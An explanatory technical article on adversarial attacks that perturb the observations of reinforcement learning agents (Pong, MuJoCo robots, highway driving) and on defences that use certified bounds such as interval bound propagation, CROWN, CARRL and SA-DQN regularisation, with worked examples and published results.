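# Certified bounds as regularisers for reinforcement learning policies, and the damage done by attacks that still succeed

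## How can a small change in what an agent observes cost it the whole task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In most current systems a neural network chooses the actions, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to input changes that no person would notice but that can alter the output. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that trained agents share this weakness. In one example, an agent that plays the video game Pong well misses the ball and loses the point after a change to the screen image so faint that it disappears when the image is saved in an ordinary 8-bit format.

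One family of defences uses certified bounds, which are proved limits on what the network can output for any input close to the true one. These defences turn the bounds into a regulariser, a term in the training loss that penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input. To judge how well this works, we need some terms from reinforcement learning and a precise account of what an attacker may change.

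### The basics, in a game of Pong

Pong is a simulated game of table tennis. Each side moves a paddle up or down to return the ball, a miss gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins. The full *state* of the game at any moment is the position and motion of the ball and both paddles. The agent receives an *observation* of the state, here the pixels on the screen, and picks an *action*, such as moving up or down. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. At each step, its reward is +1 if it wins a point, −1 if it loses one and 0 otherwise.

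A whole game is one *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. The return then becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and with γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Test results are normally undiscounted totals, so they range from −21 if the agent loses every rally to +21 if it wins every rally.

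The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the policy can expect from that state. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose the ball is about to arrive and only an upward move will meet it, with a Q-value of 0.8 for up and −0.9 for down. If the policy moves up nine times in ten, the state has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the advantage is 0.17 for up and −1.53 for down. When the ball is at the far end of the screen, the two Q-values might be 0.50 and 0.49, because the agent has plenty of time to correct a wrong move.

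*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values from the screen. Its input is the last four frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and it outputs one Q-value for each action the game allows. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The Q-value of an action should equal the reward that follows plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, and each training update adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between the two. During training, the agent also makes some moves at random so that it tries actions with low estimates. After training, only the ranking of the Q-values matters, so the paddle goes down if the Q-value for down is even slightly higher than the Q-value for up.

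*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action taken. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. Large updates are risky, since one batch of play is poor evidence about a very different policy. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A, where the clip keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than a fifth does not increase this objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, this setting reached an average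 score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1; without the clip, the average was −0.39. PPO can also handle continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, by having the network output the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.

### What the attacker may change

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out a threat model, or definition of what an attacker may do, that later work has largely kept. The attack takes place after training, when the policy is fixed. At each step the attacker replaces the true observation s with a false one, ŝ, each component of which may differ from the same component of s by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the environment's next state depends on that action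 and the true state. In Pong, for example, changing the pixels the policy sees does not itself move the ball. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty satellite-navigation reading and drives into a wall. In most tests the attacker knows the network's weights and can use them to compute the attack, but cannot alter the environment directly.

The limit ε covers only false observations that stay close to the truth. An attacker with an image generator could redraw the scene to show a different situation. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which works within the ε limit, explicitly excludes such attacks, and a result for a given ε is no evidence about them.

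An agent can fail completely even when the attack stays within the limit. Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and let each one change by at most ε = 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary images. Under attack, an undefended DQN's average score on Pong fell from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Its score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

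Tiny changes to an observation can make an agent fail the whole task because their effects add up across many inputs. The DQN input consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and the attacker may change every one. Huang and colleagues reason from the simplest case, an output that is a weighted sum of the inputs. The most effective attack raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, which shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If every weight had size 0.01, a radius of 1/255 would shift the output by about 1.1, which is more than a whole point on the scale of Q-values in Pong. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by less than 0.01.

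A trained network often behaves like a weighted sum over surprisingly large regions of its input space. An attacker can therefore use its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, to work out which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method pushes every pixel this way in a single step. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found the method orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong.

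### How often an attack works, and how much it costs

An observation attack succeeds when it changes the action the policy selects. Its damage is the nominal return, which the agent collects when nobody interferes, minus the attacked return, which it collects under attack. A successful attack can do a lot of damage or almost none. In the rally above, changing up to down lowers the expected return by 1.7 points when the ball is about to arrive and by 0.01 when it is far away, though each change counts as one successful attack.

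Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show with a trained Pong agent that the damage from a perturbation depends on when it is applied. At step 84, with the ball close to the paddle, a perturbation turned an upward move into a downward one and the agent missed. At step 25, with the ball far away, a perturbation had no effect on the reward. They observe that an attack on an agent should be measured by how much reward it removes, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label.

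Over an episode, the damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss when one does. A defence that reduces the share may not reduce the loss, and vice versa. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports both success rates and scores for a simulated motorway, where each of the policies compared earns about 22 points when not attacked. Against a policy trained with a penalty built from certified bounds, only 5 per cent of attempts changed the action, yet the score dropped to 4.16. Against a policy trained to reduce regret, the return that attacks take away, 60 per cent of attempts changed the action and the score was still 20.1. These figures illustrate the distinction between share and loss but are not enough to measure it, because they come from an example set with six attempted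 attacks on one policy and eight on the other.

A single changed action can make an agent fail the whole task because it alters every state that follows. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. Heavy interference with the agent's observations makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible, but the agent can recover from the same interference on open ground, where many neighbouring states lead to similar futures.

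An agent can also be this fragile without a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a small grid with a goal and several traps, and gave the agent an exact look-up table in place of a network. The attacker could misreport the agent's position by at most one cell, yet it kept the agent from the goal and repeatedly drove it into a trap. They conclude that two weaknesses need to be addressed: networks can respond erratically to small input changes, and some policies are intrinsically fragile. Smoothing the network, they note, does not explicitly address the second. This matters for any method built on certified bounds, because those bounds describe the network and contain no information about where the traps are.

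### The attacks used in tests

Researchers want to know the worst-case return, which is the lowest expected return that any attacker within ε can force. They can't try every attacker, so they test a few. The return under any one of these shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

Many attackers are myopic, meaning that they choose the best perturbation for the current step and ignore the rest of the episode. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small gradient steps and brings the observation back within the limit ε after each. Against a DQN, it searches for any observation that gives a different action the highest value. MinBest, the objective behind the attacks of Huang and colleagues, minimises the probability of the action the policy currently favours. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) moves the policy's output as far as it can from the original, whether or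 not the new action is worse.

Robust Sarsa (RS), from the same 2020 paper as MAD, does consider how bad each action is. The attacker first learns Q-values for the trained policy by observing it act, then looks for an observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Those Q-values estimate the return over the rest of the episode, but only for an agent that is not attacked again, so RS cannot plan one error to set up another.

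Small changes to what an agent observes can make it fail the whole task when the attacker plans ahead. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a path that has a trap beside it. A short-sighted attacker only stops the agent from taking its best step, while the strongest attacker leads it step by step into the trap. SA-RL, the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues (2021), is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose action is the perturbation and whose reward is the negative of the victim's reward. It doesn't need access to the victim's weights, and if its training reached the true optimum, it would reduce the victim's return to exactly the worst case.

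PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues, has the same goal but splits the work into two parts. At each step, a learned "director" chooses which way to push the policy's choice, and a separate calculation finds the perturbation that pushes it furthest in that direction. This calculation does need the victim's weights. For a DQN on an Atari game, the director chooses from at most 18 actions, whereas SA-RL must learn to set thousands of pixel values.

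This saving can determine whether a learned attack on images works. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN on Pong with ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step. Random noise left the score at 21, while MAD lowered it to 15, MinBest to −10 and PA-AD to −21. SA-RL lowered it only to 20 with the same number of training steps as PA-AD, so planning over the whole episode helps only if the attacker manages to learn a plan. Learned attackers are also sensitive to their settings. For that reason, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran 2,328 differently configured RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against each defence in each environment.

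The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues perturbs observations only at chosen steps, to escape detection. The attacker acts when the gap between the policy's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a strong preference means the choice matters. The perturbation is meant to make the agent take its least preferred action. On five Atari games, this removed as much reward as attacking at every step, while attacking only a quarter as often. Belaire and colleagues class it among the attacks with a longer horizon, although its rule for when to attack uses only the current step.

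### The test environments and their scores

Most experiments use three groups of environments. The first is a set of Atari 2600 games, with pixels as observations and a small set of actions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that DQN used the same architecture and training procedure for all of them, although a network trained on one game could not play another well. Scores are in game points, and their scales differ widely. Pong runs from −21 to +21, a good Freeway agent makes about 34, and RoadRunner scores reach the tens of thousands, so a twenty-point loss that would be severe in Pong is negligible in RoadRunner.

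MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a simple robot: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant or Humanoid. Observations are lists of numbers, 11 for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid, and ε applies after rescaling them to a common range of variation. Reward comes mainly from moving forward. A competent policy earns several thousand points, a robot that falls or stops early earns a few hundred, and a negative score can mean that the attacker has made it run backwards, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed with Ant and HalfCheetah. Actions here are continuous, so almost any perturbation changes them a little. A success rate therefore tells one next to nothing, and researchers report the return. Sun and colleagues measured these average scores for undefended PPO policies:

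| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On all four robots, the attackers that plan ahead did more damage than the short-sighted ones, and on HalfCheetah SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. A policy that looks robust when tested only against MAD, a short-sighted attack, may still have almost no defence against an attacker that plans ahead.

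Highway is a set of driving simulations that covers a straight multi-lane road, a merge, a roundabout and an intersection. The agent observes the coordinates, speeds and headings of its own car and those nearby, chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, and earns points for time in the fast lane without a collision. Because the actions are discrete, researchers can count successful attacks and lost points in the same run. In tests by Belaire and colleagues, the learned attacker slightly shifts the reported position of a neighbouring vehicle.

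## How can one prove what a policy network will output when its input is uncertain?

A policy that survives every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody tried. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from image classification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small digit classifier with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network still classified a handwritten eight correctly, but an exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

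A larger network has too many possible observations to try them all. Even if each of the 28,224 numbers in a DQN's input could only rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible inputs would have more than 13,000 digits. Exact solvers can skip most of these, but the search is still hard. Finding the smallest input change that alters the output of a ReLU network, the kind most policies use, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that one exact solver, Reluplex, can take several hours on a network with five inputs and 300 units.

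Certified bounds are faster to compute than the exact range of a network's outputs, but they may be wider than that range. For any input change up to a given size, the output provably stays inside them. If the policy's chosen action scores highest everywhere within the bounds, no attack up to that size can change it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the action may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose.

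### Interval bound propagation

A typical policy network alternates between linear layers and ReLUs (rectified linear units). A linear layer takes weighted sums of its inputs x, using a table of weights W, and adds a list of constants b, which gives z = Wx + b. A ReLU then replaces each negative result with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The convolutional layers that process images in a DQN count as linear here.

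Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in this calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Each input starts as the interval from s − ε to s + ε. For a linear layer, it is easiest to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The layer's outputs then have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius grows with the size of each weight whatever its sign, because the worst case pushes every input in the direction that does most harm. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Repeating these two steps layer by layer gives an interval for each output. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two forward passes, a forward pass being one ordinary run of the network, since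 each linear layer needs two matrix multiplications where it normally needs one.

A network with one input and two actions is small enough to work through by hand. Let its hidden units be h1 = ReLU(2s − 1) and h2 = ReLU(s), and let its Q-values be Q(A) = 2·h1 − h2 and Q(B) = h2 − 0.5·h1. The true input is s = 1, and ε = 0.1.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
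| s | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| h1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Q(A) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Q(B) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | always 0.5 |

Without an attack, the policy picks A, which scores 1 against 0.5 for B. The two output intervals overlap between 0.5 and 0.7, so IBP cannot rule out an observation that makes B look better, and A is not certified, even though no such observation exists. The lower limit of 0.5 for Q(A) combines h1 = 0.8, which occurs only when s is 0.9, with h2 = 1.1, which occurs only when s is 1.1. IBP combines them because intervals contain no information about which values can occur together.

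The choice of action depends only on the gap between the two Q-values, so it makes sense to bound that gap directly. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last linear layer into the comparison, which here gives Q(A) − Q(B) = 2.5·h1 − 2·h2. This helps when both Q-values rise with the same hidden unit, because part of the uncertainty then cancels. In this network each hidden unit moves the two Q-values in opposite directions, so nothing cancels and the lower limit is still 2.5 × 0.8 − 2 × 1.1 = −0.2.

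To get a proof, we have to trace the gap back to s. Both ReLUs receive positive inputs over the whole range, so h1 is 2s − 1 and h2 is s. The gap is therefore 2.5(2s − 1) − 2s = 3s − 2.5. Its smallest value is 0.2, at s = 0.9, which is above zero, so A is safe. With intervals, the lower limit on the gap is 0.5 − 7ε, which certifies A up to a radius of about 0.07. Tracing the gap back to s raises the lower limit to 0.5 − 3ε, which certifies A up to a radius of about 0.17, the true maximum.

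### Convex relaxation

Tracing back is exact only if every ReLU stays on or stays off across the whole range of inputs. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be positive for some observations in that range and negative for others. Convex relaxation encloses the bent graph of an undecided ReLU between two straight lines.

Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between −3 and 1. The output is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and the line joining these points, 0.25(z + 3), is never below the ReLU. For a general range from l to u that spans 0, this upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower bound. Fast-Lin, an early method, gives both lines the same slope. Here that is 0.25, so the lower line drops to −0.75 at z = −3, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) can choose the lower line's slope separately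 for each unit. Choosing 0 here cuts the area between the ReLU and the lower line from 1.5 to 0.5.

CROWN then works backwards from whatever it has to bound, such as the gap between two Q-values. For a lower bound, the steps are:

1. Write the gap as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line.
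3. Each line depends on that unit's input, which is a weighted sum of units one layer further back. Substitute these sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the observation is left.

The result is a linear function, a·s + c, that lies on or below the true gap for every observation within ε. Its lowest value over those observations is a·s + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). As before, ε times the sum of absolute weights is the furthest an attacker can shift the weighted sum. In the example, a = 3 and c = −2.5, so the lowest value is 3 − 2.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, for which it draws different lines.

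The lines for a hidden unit depend on l and u, so the program must compute a range for every hidden unit before it can bound the outputs. Running the backward procedure from each hidden unit in turn gives tight ranges but is slow. Zhang and colleagues could use CROWN to certify a radius for a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, and the radii were up to 26 per cent larger than those from Fast-Lin. A minute is fast enough for inspecting one decision but too slow for training, which requires bounds for every state in every batch.

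A hybrid method reduces computation by taking the hidden ranges from IBP and running the backward procedure only from the outputs. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it to train their policies and estimated that an efficient implementation needs about three times the computation of a forward pass, whereas the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower than a forward pass. They avoided plain IBP because other researchers had found training with it unstable and hard to reproduce. Gowal and colleagues had reported stable training with IBP, provided that ε starts at zero and rises slowly. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, also chose IBP because it is fast.

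Researchers used to derive and program these relaxations by hand for each type of network, mostly simple layered ones. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA (short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), a tool that derives them automatically for almost any architecture, much as standard software derives gradients. It can also bound the effect of changes inside the network, such as changes to its weights. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it as a black box to add certified bounds to several reinforcement learning algorithms without new derivations.

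### Certified actions, and what a certificate covers

An action is certified if the policy provably still chooses it for every observation within ε of the current state. For a DQN that picks action a* in state s, one computes, for each other action a, an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all observations ŝ within ε of s. If none of these bounds is above zero, a* is certified. The action certification rate is the share of actions taken during an episode that pass this test. It has no direct equivalent for continuous actions, where the same tools instead bound how far the action can move.

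An agent can run this test while it is under attack, even though it sees only the false observation. If the attack shifts the observation by at most ε, the true state is one of the inputs within ε of what the agent sees. So if all of those inputs lead to the same action, the true state does too.

A certificate covers one state, one radius and one step, and a policy certified at one radius can fail at a larger one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a Pong policy trained with SA-DQN, which builds a penalty from certified bounds. Every action the policy took was certified at ε = 1/255. Under PGD attack it kept its perfect score of 21 at that radius and at 3/255, where it had no guarantee, but at 5/255 it scored −19.75, close to the worst possible.

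A high certification rate also describes only the states that the agent visited during the test. An episode with a different start will contain new states, and the network's output has to be certified again in each of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore decline to call such training a "certified defense". They consider this common name misleading because the training cannot provide certificates on unseen data.

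Each certificate covers only one step. If every action in an episode is certified, no attacker within ε can change the episode or its return. But a single uncertified action can lead to states that the original episode never reached, so the certificates for the later steps no longer apply. A high certification rate is therefore not enough to guarantee the total reward.

A certificate also does not show that an action is good. For example, a policy that ignores the screen and always moves up has a certification rate of 100 per cent but would play Pong very badly.

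### CARRL: picking the action with the best guarantee

If the test fails to certify the agent's preferred action, the agent still has to choose one. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) proposed a rule for this situation, called CARRL, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CARRL works with an already trained DQN. At each step, the agent computes a certified lower bound on each action's Q-value over all the true states consistent with the observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

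In the two-action example, suppose that the agent observes s = 1. With ε = 0.1, Q(A) is at least 0.7 and Q(B) is 0.5, so CARRL picks A, as an ordinary DQN would. With ε = 0.2, Q(A) could be as low as 0.4 while Q(B) is still 0.5, so CARRL switches to B. Switching lowers the value by 0.5 if the observation is correct and raises it by 0.1 if the observation is wrong by the full ε in the unfavourable direction. CARRL makes the switch regardless of the size of the possible loss, because it compares only the actions' worst-case values.

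*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) adds a bound on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. Whatever the true state is, the difference in Q-value is at most the highest upper bound on any action minus the lower bound on the chosen one. For the switch to B, that is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. This guarantee applies to the network's Q-values, and it holds for the real task only if those values are correct. Everett and colleagues assume that they are, but acknowledge that a trained DQN will not meet this assumption exactly.

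The main test of CARRL was a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot moves at one metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The attacker misreports the other agent's position by up to 0.23 metres, aiming to trigger the action with the lowest Q-value. CARRL allows a separate ε for each component of the observation, so the researchers could treat the other agent's position as uncertain and everything else as exact. As ε increased, collisions became rarer under both attacks and random noise, and the benefit was greatest against the largest perturbations. Reward also rose until ε reached about 0.1.

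In the 2019 experiments, reward dropped sharply once ε exceeded about 0.1, because the robot became so cautious that it ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. In the 2020 version, the sharp drop came at about 0.2. The guarantee holds only if the agent's ε is at least as large as the attacker's, so a guarantee against an attack of 0.23 metres requires an ε at which the robot already performs badly.

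The second task was cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 200. The results show a clear recovery at moderate settings:

| Disturbance | Undisturbed DQN | Disturbed DQN | With CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of up to 0.25 (2019) | 199 | 141 | 180, with ε = 0.05 |
| Attack of up to 0.075 (2020) | 200 | 105 | 200, with ε = 0.1 |

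Here too, reward fell steeply when ε was much larger than the disturbance.

Loose bounds explain only part of this caution. Everett and colleagues compared true and certified values for one action in the collision task. At a large ε, the lowest Q-value they found by dense sampling was 0.3, while the certified bound was 0.16. But when they replaced the Fast-Lin bounds with tighter bounds that were slower to compute, the robot chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time for ε below 0.1. Lütjens and colleagues point to two other causes. A large ε includes states far from the training data, where the Q-values are unreliable. And sometimes every available action could lead to a collision in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case stops or retreats.

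CARRL takes little time to run on small networks. Computing the bounds raised the time for one pass from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole, where the network has two layers of 4 units, and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in the collision task, where it has two layers of 64. The researchers also tried CARRL on Pong, against an attacker who shifts the image of the ball downwards by a few pixels. There were so few possible shifts that the agent could evaluate the network on each one, without certified bounds. The good results in Pong are therefore no evidence that bounds on an ordinary image network are tight enough to guide a choice of action.

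### Why ordinary networks yield no certificates

The bounds are useless for certifying the actions of an ordinary image network. Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the action certification rate of a standard DQN at ε = 1/255 on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and it was 0 in all four games.

Part of the reason is that these policies really are fragile at this radius, and even the tightest bound can't certify an action that an attacker can change. Standard training also doesn't push the network's Q-values apart. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a tiny error in the bounds is enough to prevent a certificate.

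The bounds are also far too wide. Suppose that each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or -0.1, half of them positive and half negative. IBP multiplies the radius by 100 × 0.1 = 10 at each layer, because it allows all 100 inputs to take their worst values at once. If the inputs varied independently, the typical spread would not grow. A DQN has five layers of weights, so a radius of 1/255 grows to about 390, in a game where winning a point is worth 1. ReLUs that stay off would reduce this figure, but the bounds would still be far too wide.

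Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds because it tracks some of the dependence between units, but its bounds also loosen from layer to layer. The wider the range of a unit's input, the more likely it is to include zero and leave the ReLU undecided. Each undecided ReLU adds a gap between the two lines that bound it, which widens the ranges in the next layer and leaves more ReLUs there undecided.

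A state can lack a certificate because the policy is fragile there or because the bounds are too loose. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their networks against perturbations found by PGD, without using certified bounds. Under a PGD attack it still scored 21 on Pong and 23.7 on Freeway, where a standard DQN scored −21 and 0, yet its certification rate was 0 in both games. An unchanged score doesn't prove that every action stayed the same, but a policy that plays perfect Pong under attack is unlikely to be vulnerable at every step, so loose bounds probably explain most of the missing certificates on Pong.

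Tighter bounds are an option, but they take longer to compute. The alternative is to change the network so that quickly computed bounds become tight. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers so that even the worst outputs allowed by the IBP intervals gave the right answer. The training produced weights that kept the intervals narrow, and the results beat those of methods with more sophisticated bounds. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the share of test images for which an exact solver could not rule out a wrong answer fell to 8.05 per cent, from a previous best of 19.32. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share was 67.96 per cent at ε = 8/255.

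Pong is closer to the easy end of this scale. When Zhang and colleagues added certified bounds to the training loss of a DQN, the network's certification rate on Pong rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

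## How is a bound turned into a penalty for changing the action?

The training loss that made the Pong policy certifiable adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss. The penalty grows when a small change in the observation could change the action. Zhang and colleagues derived it in 2020 from a theorem about how much an attacker can reduce a policy's return. They built versions for three algorithms and called the resulting methods SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, where SA stands for "state-adversarial".

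### The strongest attacker against a fixed policy

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a probability p(s′|s, a) of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ. The state-adversarial MDP adds B(s), the set of observations an attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation within ε of s. If the attacker shows ŝ, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|ŝ). An older model, the partially observable MDP, also gives the agent imperfect observations, but its errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas the attacker here picks whichever error does the most harm.

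For a fixed policy, let Ṽ(s) be the worst-case return from state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

For each false observation, the attacker works out how likely the agent is to take each action, then uses those probabilities to average the reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state, Ṽ. It shows the agent the observation with the lowest average. Since Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, one starts with zero for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.99 a hundred passes cut it to about 37% of its original size or less.

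The proof treats the attacker as an agent in an ordinary MDP, as SA-RL does. Every finite MDP has a best policy that needs no memory or random choices, so the strongest attacker against a fixed policy doesn't need them either. But the exact calculation has to go through every state, and there are far too many possible Atari screens for that.

### Why there may be no best policy

Choosing the policy is harder than choosing the attack. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving on from S1 earns 1 point, staying in S2 or S3 earns 1 point, and the other choices earn nothing. The attacker may report any state as any other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning 1 point at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

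| Policy | Value without attack (S1, S2, S3) | Worst-case value (S1, S2, S3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The first policy is optimal without an attack but earns no reward under one. The attacker reports S2 and S3 as S1, so the agent moves on without reward until it reaches S1. The attacker then reports S1 as S2, so the agent stays there for ever. The other three policies ignore the observation, so false observations cannot affect them.

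In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Here, no deterministic policy matches the random one in all three states. There is also no policy that uses only the current observation and is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2, as "always stay" does, and at least 50 from S1, as the random policy does. To earn 100 from S2, it must stay there whatever state the attacker reports, including S1. But then it also stays in S1, where staying earns nothing. Policies can still be ranked from a given starting state. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a policy with memory could do better.

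The example depends on an attacker who can make the agent confuse states that need different actions, which is less common when ε is small. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that, if the optimal Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, almost every state with a single best action has some radius within which that action stays best. The radius varies from state to state, so at any fixed ε the conflict can remain in some states. These states all lie within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the Q-values jump.

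### A limit on the lost return

Even without a best policy, one can bound how much a given policy loses. The bound uses the *total variation distance* between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a policy moves up with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state and 0.7 when it sees a false one, and otherwise moves down. The distance is then (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no possible action in common.

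Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues states that, in every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × D,

where D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any state and at any observation the attacker may show there. They gave the constant as α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|, where max|R| is the largest reward or penalty for one step. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues pointed out that the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. The corrected constant is

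α = 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this changes α from 19,802 to 20,000, so the slip makes little difference in practice. The size of the constant matters much more. The discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The theorem is therefore informative only when 20,000 × D is below 200, which requires D below 0.01. The distance of 0.2 in the example above gives a limit of 4,000. Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the threshold for D is always 1 − γ.

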